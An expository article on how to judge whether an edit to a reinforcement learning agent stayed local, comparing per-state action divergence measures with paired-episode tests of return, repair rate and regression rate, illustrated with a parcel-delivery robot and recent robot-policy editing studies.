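# Judging whether an edit to a reinforcement learning agent stayed local: action changes per state versus change in return

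## What an edit to an agent is, and two meanings of "local"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Such agents play games, fly drones and move robot arms. They also have faults, and retraining an agent from scratch to fix one fault takes a lot of computation. Editing the agent takes less. An edit changes some of the numbers inside the agent to change one particular behaviour, and the editor then has to show that the rest of the behaviour is intact.

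An edit is *local* if it leaves the rest alone, and its *locality* is the degree to which it does so. For agents, this definition is ambiguous, because "leaves alone" can mean that the agent does the same things as before or that it does equally well. An edit can score well on one of these meanings and badly on the other.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot carries parcels from an office building's mail room to people's desks. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, including everything that matters for what happens next. In one state, it is at the junction by the lifts, holding a parcel, with half its battery left. An *action* is something it can do there, such as turning left. Its *policy* is the rule that gives every action a probability in each state. At the junction, for example, it turns left nine times in ten and right otherwise. In most current agents the policy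 is a neural network, and the network's *weights* are the stored numbers that determine what it computes. An *episode* is one complete run, here one delivery, which ends when the parcel arrives or the time runs out.

The *return* is the total reward of an episode. If the robot earns 1 for a delivered parcel and nothing otherwise, every episode has a return of 1 or 0, and the average return is simply the success rate. Many tasks also discount: a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some $\gamma$ below 1, so that a quick delivery beats a slow one. *Policy as Data* (2026), a paper on training methods, defines the average return of a policy $\pi$ as this discounted total, averaged over episodes:

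$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes that the agent runs under $\pi$.

The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose the robot delivers 90% of its parcels after turning left at the junction, and 40% after turning right, because it sometimes finds its way back in time. Without discounting, the Q-values of the two turns are 0.9 and 0.4. Since the robot turns left nine times in ten, its average return from the junction, $V^\pi(s)$, is 0.85. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus that average, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, so the advantage is 0.05 for turning left and −0.45 for turning right. *Reinforcement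 Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains the advantage as the benefit of picking one action and then returning to the policy, compared with following the policy throughout.

The *visited states* are the states a policy reaches when it runs, weighted by how often it reaches them. With discounting, early visits weigh more: $d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t=s)$. The robot passes the lifts on nearly every delivery and never gets to the roof terrace, so what its policy would do there doesn't affect its return. But an edit can change the visited states, because they depend on the policy. If an edit makes the robot turn right at the junction, the robot will spend its time in corridors it hardly ever entered before.

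### What counts as an edit

An edit is a change to a trained agent's weights or activations, made to correct a particular behaviour. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output, and unlike weights, they change from one input to the next. An edit's *target states* are the states in which it should change what the agent does.

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, edited the weights of π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. In simulation, the policy could turn on a stove when the instruction used familiar words, but it picked up a plate when the instruction was to "activate the cooking appliances heat source". They had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, look for the words that caused the failures and move their embeddings (the vectors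 that represent pieces of text inside the policy) towards those of words like "stove" and "bowl". The best of three such edits changed 65 of the 257,152 rows in the embedding table, less than 0.004% of the policy's parameters. The target states are unusually easy to identify here because they are the ones in which the instruction contains an edited piece of text.

Editing an agent's activations leaves its weights unchanged. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of a policy that flies small drones to their goals around obstacles. At each step, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to convert the activations at one layer into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a few selected features, they replace the value $\ell$ with $m\ell+c$, where a small extra policy chooses $m$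 and $c$ at each step. They then convert the features back into activations and pass them through the rest of the frozen network. This made the drones hold a formation or keep out of view of surveillance cameras, neither of which was part of the original training.

One can also run a short repair fine-tune, training the agent on examples of the fault until it is gone. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest version, which runs gradient descent on an error term until the model gives the required answer, for at most ten steps. Plain gradient descent on the paper's image classifier needed about 3.5 steps on average.

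Full retraining starts over with the original data plus examples that cover the mistake. Sinitsin and colleagues list it as a common but resource-intensive workaround. It also produces a new agent, which has to go through all its tests again. Das and colleagues raise the same objection to fine-tuning, which risks catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, and then requires someone to validate the policy again. Fine-tuning to repair a mistake therefore differs from retraining only in degree, and editing saves work overall only if there is a reliable way to show that most of the old agent has been preserved.

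Some patches in this area change a learned reward instead of an agent. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lower a learned reward in regions where it reinforces unwanted behaviour, then train an agent on the corrected reward. "Locality" in their paper means closeness in the reward model's internal representation, which differs from both meanings of "local" in this section.

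### Where the word "locality" comes from

Before the word "local" was used for edits to agents, Sinitsin and colleagues asked that an edit to a neural network be reliable, local and efficient. They called an edit local if it changed as few predictions as possible on a control set of unrelated inputs. In their experiments, though, they reported "drawdown", the change in the model's test error. These quantities differ because a classifier that swaps one wrong label for another changes its prediction but not its error rate.

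Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, applied the idea to facts in language models. Their editor, MEND, uses small auxiliary networks to turn the training gradient for one corrected answer into a weight change. Correcting the model's answer about who is prime minister of the UK, for example, should not change its answer about which team Messi plays for. They defined an editor as local if the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, stays small between the old and new answers to unrelated questions. They too measured drawdown, as lost accuracy or as worse prediction of ordinary text. Both meanings were therefore present early on, apparently without causing trouble, perhaps because the edits were to isolated facts.

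Whether a test detects unintended changes depends on the choice of control questions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, an editor that writes a single fact into one layer, and used the term "specificity" for leaving other facts unchanged. Unrelated facts from a large pool showed hardly any damage. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on them, and the edited models scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, whichever editor was used. Spillover is more likely on neighbouring subjects, and for these Meng and colleagues checked how often the true answer still outranked the newly inserted one. Plain fine-tuning cut that share from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME kept it at 75.4%. In one example, they taught the model that Pierre Curie worked in medicine and then asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. The unedited model had wrongly placed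 Millikan in astronomy. The model edited with ROME still did, and they counted that as a success.

*ROSE* (2026), a paper on editing models that handle both images and text, still defines locality as the share of unrelated questions that the original and edited models answer the same way.

By 2024 there was good evidence that this requirement was too weak. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editors, including MEND and ROME, on three language models and eight tasks such as reasoning, summarising and dialogue. Performance tended to fall as edits accumulated, and a single edit with an editor called KN reduced it to nearly zero on every task. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) calls the decline after long sequences of edits the "muting effect". Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, explain that locality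 tests had missed the damage because they draw their control questions from the same distribution as the edits, so a test made of encyclopedic facts cannot detect a loss of arithmetic or programming ability. They cite work from 2025 in which editing programming models cut the share of valid code they produced by up to 86 percentage points.

Recent studies still find that an edited model can do well on locality tests while losing general ability. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in a row with five pairings of model and editor. Three of the five fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, even though every edit registered as successful and locality looked normal. *MedKIT* (2026), an evaluation on medical knowledge, found a milder case in which the editor WISE largely preserved neighbouring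 facts but the edited model lost 10% on a measure of general competence.

Newer editors do much better. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error on new facts only as long as the loss on a reference set of other material hardly changes. After 3,000 edits, the model solved 76.0% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 73.5% before editing and 45.5% with the earlier editor AlphaEdit. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports accuracy on three language tasks within 1–2% of the unedited model's after 500 edits. With RECT, the remedy that Gu and colleagues had proposed, accuracy was close to zero after 100. Editors can therefore avoid collapse, but a good locality score is no evidence that they have.

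Benchmarks of ability can also miss changes that matter for agents. One of Anand's edited models kept exactly the same MMLU score but became worse at judging when to rely on a retrieved document over its own memory. Its accuracy on questions with conflicting documents fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

### Two readings for agents

For an agent, the states outside the target states play the role that unrelated questions play in testing an edit to a language model. A language model's answer to one test question doesn't change which question comes next, but an agent's action affects which state it reaches next.

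An edit is local on the *action reading* if the agent acts as before in every state outside the target states, and local on the *result reading* if the agent achieves as much as before.

The case for the action reading is that a reward can omit behavior that matters. Malomgré and Simoens start from the difficulty of specifying a reward, using the example of a walking robot whose learned reward function might also reward standing still in an odd pose. The parcel robot's reward counts parcels. Suppose the robot also happened to learn in training to slow down near people. An edit could remove that habit without reducing deliveries, so comparing returns would not reveal the change. Comparing actions would, provided that the test states include people.

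The result reading usefully ignores differences that have no consequences. If two corridors of equal length lead to the same desk, it hardly matters which one the edited robot takes, and the difference is no reason to reject a good repair. Requiring strict sameness also narrows the choice of edits. Ikram and colleagues prove, for a single layer, that the weight changes AlphaEdit allows, which keep the layer's response to the reference inputs fixed, all lie within the larger set that their own approximate test of unchanged performance allows. For some edits, the action reading applies to almost no states. The drones of Das and colleagues fly under an altered policy at every step, so hardly any state lies outside the target, and it makes more sense to check whether they still reach their goals without crashing.

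Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two meanings of "local". If an instruction contains no edited piece of text, the policy uses the same numbers as before, so with the same images and the same random noise it must produce the same movements. This guarantee about actions needs no experiment. They tested outcomes separately, running 430 episodes with such instructions under their best edit, and every episode ended as it had with the old weights. In another 360 episodes, also with no edited text in the instructions, one episode ended differently under each of their other two edits. They don't attribute this to the edits, because tiny differences in how the simulator draws its images can change an episode.

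An edited agent can choose the same action as the old agent in almost every state and still fail at a task that the old agent completed. It can also act differently in most of the states it meets without losing any return.

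## Measuring how far the actions moved, state by state

An editor can check whether an edit kept action changes local without letting the edited agent act. In an *offline check*, the editor computes what the old and edited agents would do in each recorded state and compares the two. A *closed-loop test* lets the agent act, so its own actions determine which states it meets next. An offline check needs a set of states, a *per-state divergence* (a number for how far apart the two agents are in one state), and a way of combining these numbers. Changing any of the three can turn a bad result into a good one.

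### One state, five numbers

At the junction by the lifts, the unedited parcel robot turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Suppose an edit meant for some other situation changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the edited one.

The *total variation* is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left|\pi(a|s)-\pi'(a|s)\right|=\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0.3$$

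The total variation distance between two policies' action probabilities in a state lies between 0 and 1. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used it in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* to track how much a policy changes during training. They point out that for greedy agents, which always take the action they rate highest, it is 1 in a state where the action changed and 0 elsewhere. For agents that choose at random, it can be read as how often the old and edited agents act differently when they share a random number. For example, a robot might turn left if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9 before the edit, and below 0.6 after it. Given the same number, the two versions take different turns only when it falls between 0.6 and 0.9, which happens 30% of the time, so the distance is 0.3.

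The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi'(a|s)}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.226$$

Swapping the policies gives a different number:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)=0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}=0.311$$

The first version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi')$, averages over what the old agent did, so it is large when the edited agent has stopped doing something the old one used to do. The second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi)$, is large when the edited agent has started doing something the old one hardly ever did. Suppose the robot used to open a fire door on one visit in a million and now opens it on one in a hundred. The second version is then 0.082, but the first is only 0.010. New behaviour is usually the bigger worry after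 an edit, which is a reason to prefer the second version, but the first would show more clearly if the robot no longer stopped for people.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids the choice of direction by comparing both policies with their average $M=\tfrac12(\pi+\pi')$, which at the junction is 0.75 and 0.25:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,M)=\tfrac12(0.0725+0.0541)=0.063$$

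*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, studies how reinforcement learning changes language models. It uses Jensen-Shannon divergence rather than KL divergence because Jensen-Shannon is symmetric, never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.693$, and is defined even where KL is not.

The *agreement rate* is the share of tested states in which both agents choose the same action. For greedy choices in $n$ states it is

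$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a\pi(a|s_i)=\arg\max_a\pi'(a|s_i)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the top actions match and 0 if not. Left is still the likelier turn at the junction, so the agreement there is 100%, although all the divergences are positive. Two further changes, worked out the same way, show where the measures part company.

| Old → edited probabilities | KL, old to edited | KL, edited to old | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Same top action? |
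|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9/0.1 → 0.6/0.4 | 0.226 | 0.311 | 0.30 | 0.063 | yes |
| 0.9/0.1 → 1/0 | infinite | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.036 | yes |
| 0.51/0.49 → 0.49/0.51 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | no |

### Infinite divergence and hidden shifts

KL is infinite when the second policy gives probability zero to an action that the first one sometimes takes. In the second row the edited robot never turns right, so the old robot's occasional right turn contributes $0.1\ln(0.1/0)$. The output layer of most networks never produces an exact zero, but zeros appear afterwards if, for example, the agent acts greedily or a language model samples only from its most likely words. Between two greedy agents, KL is zero in states where they agree and infinite where they don't, so one changed state makes the average infinite. Replacing the zero with a small number makes KL finite, but the result depends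 on the number chosen. It is about 1.06 with a millionth and 2.44 with a trillionth. Total variation is safer in these cases because it is always finite.

A small KL guarantees a small total variation by Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. At the junction, the bound is 0.34 and the actual total variation is 0.30. The converse does not hold, as the second row shows.

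Whether agreement is good enough depends on how the agent picks its actions. If the parcel robot always takes the likelier turn, the drop in left's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change its behavior, though left now leads by only 0.2 instead of 0.8, so another edit could more easily change the robot's choice. If the robot draws its turns at random, it goes right four times as often. With the earlier Q-values of 0.9 and 0.4, using the new probabilities for one pass through the junction lowers the expected success from 85% to 70%. The agreement rate misses this loss of 0.15, which is the state's *Q-gap*, the expected return lost by acting once as the edited agent does and as the old agent from then on.

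Sampled actions, unlike top actions, can differ even when the policy hasn't changed. Two independent draws from the *unedited* robot match only 82% of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), so that is the baseline for judging the 58% match rate between one draw from each robot.

A low agreement rate can also exaggerate how far the actions moved. In the third row, the top action flips although almost no probability has moved, because the two turns were practically tied. In an example from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude, a language model, rewrote the weights of a failing policy for a simulated moon lander so that it would follow a known hand-written landing rule. The edited networks agreed with the rule in only 86–90% of visited states, but the differences did no harm overall. Where actions were nearly tied, the differences helped more often than they hurt, as measured by landings between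 the flags.

### Actions that are numbers

A robot arm's action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move in each direction, and two policies almost never produce exactly the same list. Some policies output a bell curve for each number, with a mean and a spread $\sigma$. If the edit shifts only the mean, by $\Delta\mu$, the KL divergence between the old and new curves is $(\Delta\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. The divergence therefore depends heavily on how much the agent varies its movements. A 1 cm shift gives 0.5 when the spread is 1 cm and 50 when it is 1 mm.

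Most evaluations of VLA policies measure the error in the actions directly. Much of this work concerns *quantization*, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization isn't an edit, because nobody is trying to correct a behaviour, but it too changes the weights and is supposed to leave the behaviour alone. *VLAQuantBench* (2026) recorded one 80-step episode of an uncompressed policy and played the recorded observations back to each compressed version, whatever that version would have done. The score is the mean absolute error, averaged over the 80 steps and the seven numbers in each action:

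$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{80\cdot7}\sum_{t=1}^{80}\sum_{j=1}^{7}\left|a'_{t,j}-a_{t,j}\right|$$

Here $a$ is the reference action and $a'$ is the compressed policy's action. Replaying the episode to the *uncompressed* policy gave an error of exactly zero. This control is worth using for any edit, since a nonzero error would mean that part of the measured change comes from the test itself.

An average error over the seven numbers can hide an important change in the command for the gripper, the robot's hand. π0.5, the VLA policy that Zhang and colleagues edited, outputs this command along with the movement. In the version used in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026), the robot treats the command as open or closed depending on which side of 0.5 it falls. A change from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore barely affects the mean error but can determine whether the robot drops what it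 is holding. It makes sense to score the gripper separately, as an agreement rate, and the movement as an error. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) similarly separates gripper accuracy from errors in the direction of movement.

π0.5 poses another problem. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a short sequence of movements, so even the unedited policy moves differently each time it sees the same image. Its probabilities for particular movements are also not there to be read off, which rules out a simple KL calculation. The remedy is to give both policies the same random numbers. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026), in *LoopQ*, did this on identical camera frames and measured the distance between the two action sequences relative to the length of the original one, $\|a'-a\|_2/\|a\|_2$. For several standard ways of compressing π0.5, the error ranged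 from 0.2% to 3.6%, and the robots succeeded equally often.

The comparison should include only actions that the robot will carry out. Zhang and colleagues' π0.5 policy plans ten actions, executes five and then plans again, so it never executes the last five. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) therefore compares predicted with demonstrated actions only over the steps before the next plan. Even then, errors grow the further ahead the policy predicts, so a policy that plans 100 steps ahead can look worse than one that plans 24 just because it plans further.

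### Whose states?

States from the old agent's runs are the easiest to get, since they can come from existing logs. Testing the edited agent on them shows whether it would still do the right thing in familiar situations. They don't include the states the edited agent reaches after it acts differently from the old one.

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) describes training a small network, the student, to imitate a larger teacher that plays air hockey with a robot. The researchers measured how far new situations were from the nearest one in the training data. At the 95th percentile, this distance was 16.8 times larger when the student was playing than when the teacher was. A test on the teacher's recordings would have covered few of the situations where the student most needed testing.

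The alternative is to run the edited agent and compare its action in every state it reaches with what the old agent would have done there. *ActQuant* (2026) reports such a comparison for two ways of compressing a robot policy to 2.5 bits per weight. Early in an episode, the two compressed policies' deviations from the original differed by a factor of only 1.13, so recorded opening moves could not have distinguished them. The deviations separated around the middle of the episode, and one policy completed 38 of 50 episodes while the other completed 6.

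The weakness of this set is that an edit can score better by getting the agent stuck. Suppose an edit sends the parcel robot into a dead end where the old robot would also have stood still. The longer the edited robot stays there, the more states it adds in which the two agents agree, and the better its score. Plotting the divergence against time within the episode, as *ActQuant* does, makes this visible.

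Measurements on the old agent's states and on the new agent's states can also give opposite results. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) adjusted a compressed robot policy using states from the policy's own runs instead of recorded demonstrations. The output error on the policy's own states fell in 427 of 432 layers, while the error on the demonstrations rose. In the part of the network that produces the actions, each extra 1% of error on the demonstrations went with a 4.6% reduction on the policy's own states. The ranking of two edits could therefore depend on which states are used to test them. An editor who tests on both sets should report the two results separately.

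A hand-made set can include situations that neither agent meets often, such as a person stepping out of the lift. It can also separate the target states from the rest. Abbas and Seraj did this for a fault in π0.5. When told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, the robot often let go of the cube before reaching the bowl. A different wording of the instruction usually prevented this, so they wrote that wording's internal effect into the weights. They then replayed recorded decisions with the images, robot state and random numbers fixed. The edit removed all 21 recorded early releases, which were the target states. It left unchanged all 9 decisions in which the robot had carried the cube correctly, and all 19 in which it was fetching the banana. In closed loop, successes on new starting states rose from 27 to 106 out of 128.

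But a hand-made set covers only the situations its maker thought of. Abbas and Seraj also put the same repair into the layer that outputs the actions. When replayed on the 21 early releases, this version left only two, which looks nearly as good. But it also pushed the gripper towards closing in other situations. It closed the gripper in the first plan in 94% of episodes, and none of 64 episodes succeeded, compared with 5 for the unedited policy. The robot was already holding the cube in all the early releases, so replaying them could not show what the edit did at the start of an episode.

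### Weights, averages and the worst state

After choosing the states, the editor has to decide how much each one counts. The usual score is a weighted average,

$$\overline D=\sum_s w(s)\,D(s),\qquad \sum_s w(s)=1$$

where $D(s)$ is any of the divergences above. For locality, $w(s)$ should be zero in the target states, since a good edit is supposed to change the actions there. Schaul and colleagues, who found that ordinary training changes the greedy action in a surprisingly large share of states at every update, list several options for the rest: the states met during training, the states that one fixed policy visits, or every state equally.

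Counting every state equally gives the roof terrace, which the robot never reaches, as much influence as the junction by the lifts. Weighting states by how often the robot visits them removes the terrace. This suits the result reading as long as the edit doesn't send the robot there, but it suits the action reading less well. If the robot meets a person at close quarters once in ten thousand steps, a complete change in its behavior there adds at most 0.0001 to the average total variation. Another option is to give more weight to the moments the task depends on. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* cites earlier work in which action error tracked success better when researchers measured it only during the critical parts of a demonstration.

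Even with sensible weights, a mean can hide one large change. Suppose a delivery takes 50 steps and the robot passes the junction once. An edit makes it turn right there every time and changes nothing else on the route. The total variation is 0.9 at the junction and zero in the other 49 states, which gives a mean of 0.018 and an agreement rate of 98%. But the old robot delivered only 40% of its parcels after turning right, and the edited one always turns right. An edit that shifted the probabilities by 0.018 in every state would have the same mean.

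The 95th percentile is zero because 98% of the states are unchanged, so it doesn't show the change in the other 2%. The 99th percentile and the maximum are both 0.9. A percentile shows an isolated change only if the change affects a larger share of states than lies above that percentile.

Trained networks can change this unevenly. *Sparse but Critical* compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, word by word, on text the trained model had written. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. Most of the gain in mathematical ability depended on the few remaining positions. An average over all positions would mostly have reflected those where the models barely differed.

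Bukhari and colleagues found the opposite case, in which one state dominates the mean. They compared a version of π0.5 that stores weights in 4 bits with the original on 16 camera frames. The mean error was 12.0% and the median 2.0%, and the difference came from a single frame. If the other 15 errors were all near the median, the error on that frame was around 160%. Neither the mean nor the median alone shows that the policy was accurate on nearly every frame and far off on one. On another robot policy, a method called QuantVLA had a mean error of 15% and a maximum of 28% over six frames, so the error was spread more evenly.

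The maximum is useful for finding isolated changes, but it tends to grow with the number of states tested, and it may come from a state where the choice of action makes no difference. It can also miss changes in states outside the sample. If a problem occurs in one state out of a thousand, a random sample of 300 misses it about 74% of the time. An editor should therefore report the mean, a high percentile and the maximum, along with the number of states tested, and then examine the worst states individually to see what the agent would do there.

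### An edit with a guarantee

For some edits, no sampling is needed to know where the actions are unchanged. The 65-row edit by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest example. The embedding table holds one row for each token (a word or part of a word), and the edit changed each selected row by this formula:

$$E'_i=(1-\alpha_i)E_i+\alpha_i\,\bar E_{T_i}$$

$E_i$ is the old row, $\bar E_{T_i}$ is the row of the familiar word or the average of several such rows, and $\alpha_i$ sets how far the old row moves towards it. The row for "basin" was replaced with the row for "bowl" ($\alpha=1$), while the row for "round" moved halfway towards the row for "bowl". The row for "dairy" moved halfway to the average of the rows for "cheese", "milk" and "butter", because "dairy" could mean any of them.

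Everything the policy does can then be written as

$$a=F\big(V(o),\,E[I(c)],\,z\big)$$

where $V(o)$ is the visual input, $I(c)$ the tokens in instruction $c$, $E[I(c)]$ the rows looked up for them, and $z$ the random numbers. $F$ is the rest of the network, which the edit leaves alone. With the same images and random numbers, an instruction without edited tokens gives $F$ the same three inputs as before, so the action is the same too, provided that the computer performs the calculation identically each time. The argument doesn't rely on any judgement about which words are related in meaning. It needs only the list of edited rows.

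Zhang and colleagues checked it by replaying 22 saved inputs through the old and edited policies. The actions and the internal values they had asked for were identical on all 22. But when they ran new episodes in the simulator, the starting images of paired episodes differed in 1 to 16 colour values, each by one step on a scale of 256, even though the robot's position and the random numbers matched. Each image affects the next movement, which affects the next image, so a difference that small can grow until it changes the outcome. In the simulator that Abbas and Seraj used, rerunning unchanged weights flipped about a third of paired outcomes.

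As guaranteed, no outcome changed in the 430 episodes without an edited token. The other 335 of the 765 reworded test instructions contained at least one. On these, the edit produced 48 *repairs* (episodes that only the edited policy passed) and 4 *regressions* (episodes that only the old policy passed), raising success from 74.3% to 87.5%. Success on all 765 rose from 86.3% to 92.0%.

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour an edit can affect, because the effect depends on how often people use the edited words. Sixty-five edited rows made up 0.025% of the table, yet 44% of the test instructions contained at least one of their tokens. Of the two smaller edits, one changed 18 rows, whose tokens appeared in 216 instructions, while the other changed 20 rows, whose tokens appeared in only 125. The language model that designed the edits had protected every token in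 the standard instructions, so the guarantee covers those instructions too. The test instructions were deliberately unusual, so measuring an edit's reach in practice would require counting edited tokens in the instructions that users give.

The guarantee also does not cover the quality of the change when an edited token appears. When Zhang and colleagues moved the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions, they got 7 repairs and 15 regressions. Two of the four regressions under the real edit came from instructions that indirectly describe a round food container and a high storage place. The robot could handle these instructions before the edit but not after it.

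In the target states, the action is supposed to change, so closeness to the old action is not a useful test. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the action with what the unedited policy does when asked for the same thing in familiar words. For "activate the cooktop", they measured the distance between the robot's planned movements and those for a plain request to heat up the stove. The distance was 2.409 before editing and 0.417 after one of the two smaller edits. An earlier half-strength version came much closer, at 0.123, but it was not the best candidate when the robot acted in the simulator.

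That comparison covers a single instruction and would prove little alone, but Abbas and Seraj have a stronger example. They combined their successful edit with a second one in the part of π0.5 that generates movements. In the offline check, the combined edit reproduced the actions under the better wording more closely than any of their other edits. But in closed loop it succeeded in only 43 of 64 episodes, compared with 55 for the original edit alone. It did worse mainly while fetching the banana, and they had built both edits from six recorded moments when the robot was still holding the cube.

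## Measuring how much the return changed

To measure how an edit changes the return, the editor has to run the edited agent. Chance affects every episode, so the test needs many episodes and a way to separate the edit's effect from chance. Estimating the return from old logs avoids these runs, but it works poorly for actions that the old agent rarely took.

### Running the agents in pairs

Suppose an editor has changed the parcel robot's weights so that it no longer gets stuck at glass doors. Before testing, the editor writes down what counts as a success, such as a parcel on the right desk within ten minutes, and stops changing the edit. The next step is to choose 100 starting states that played no part in designing it. Each one fixes the robot's position, battery level and parcel, and comes with a random seed, the number from which the simulator and the policy generate their random choices.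 The editor then runs the old and the edited robot once from each starting state with the same seed. This gives 100 *paired episodes*, which fall into four groups:

| | Edited robot delivers | Edited robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old robot delivers** | 84 | 1 (regression) |
| **Old robot fails** | 9 (repairs) | 6 |

The success rate rises from 85% to 93%. To judge whether that could be luck, the editor can ignore the 90 pairs in which both robots did equally well, because they don't favour either one. If the edit made no difference, each of the other ten pairs would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

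$$p=2\cdot\frac{\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}}=2\cdot\frac{1+10}{1024}\approx0.021$$

This calculation is the exact McNemar test. A nine-to-one split is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas a seven-to-three split ($p=0.34$) would not be. Treating the two sets of 100 deliveries as unrelated would give a $p$ of about 0.07 for the same success rates, because the differences between easy and hard deliveries would count as noise.

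McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs from every starting state, and runs from an easy start tend to end alike. They warn that this can make McNemar's $p$ too small, so they rely instead on bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the data, and they draw whole starting states to keep the three pairs from each state together.

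Both agents should also run in the same session, because the old agent's score from last month is a poor baseline for an edit tested today. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots with data they collect themselves, cites a policy that passed 13 of 20 trials and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, 0 of 8 from identical starting states. Results can vary in simulation too. Sheng and colleagues ran the same code eleven times on the same 324 simulated episodes, and the unaided policy's success rate varied over a range of 14.5 percentage points, for which they found no cause.

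### Repair rate and regression rate

The *repair rate* $\rho$ is the share of the old agent's failures that the edited agent passes, here 9 of 15, or 60%. The *regression rate* $\beta$ is the share of the old agent's successes that the edited agent fails, here 1 of 85, or 1.2%. If the old agent's success rate is $b$, the change in success rate is

$$\Delta=\rho(1-b)-\beta b$$

which for the parcel robot is $0.60\cdot0.15-0.012\cdot0.85=0.08$. Sheng and colleagues point out that success rises only if $\rho/\beta$ is greater than $b/(1-b)$. For a robot that already delivers 85% of its parcels, the repair rate must be at least 5.7 times the regression rate to avoid a loss. For one that delivers 99%, it must be 99 times as high, so edits to good agents can afford very few regressions.

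A net change of zero can hide many repairs and regressions. If the edit had produced 12 of each, the robot would still have delivered 85 of the 100 parcels, but 24 deliveries would have ended differently. The edit would have repaired 80% of the old failures and broken 14% of the old successes. If all 12 new failures were deliveries to the third floor, the people working there would not call the edit local.

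### A repair of 81 failures

Abbas and Seraj used paired episodes to test their edit to π0.5, the robot policy that let go of a cube before reaching the bowl. They used separate seeds for developing edits and for the final test, and their rules required a written hypothesis before each evaluation. They ran the unedited policy first for half of the 128 final starts and the edited policy first for the other half, so that drift over time would not favour either.

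Successes rose from 27 to 106, with 81 repairs (80% of the original failures) and 2 regressions (7% of the original successes). The 95% interval for the gain is 52 to 70 percentage points, and McNemar's $p$ is about $7\times10^{-22}$. The gain appeared in both halves of the test.

To check whether any weight change of that size would have helped, they also changed the same layers by the same amount in random directions and ran the resulting policy on the first 64 starts. It succeeded 9 times, compared with 50 for the real edit. The unedited policy succeeded 13 times in one run and 9 in another.

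The random edit's regression rate depends heavily on which of those two runs is the baseline, even though both used the same weights and starting states. Compared with the first run, the edit had 6 repairs and 10 regressions, so it appeared to break 77% of the old successes. Compared with the second, it had 4 of each, and the rate was 44%.

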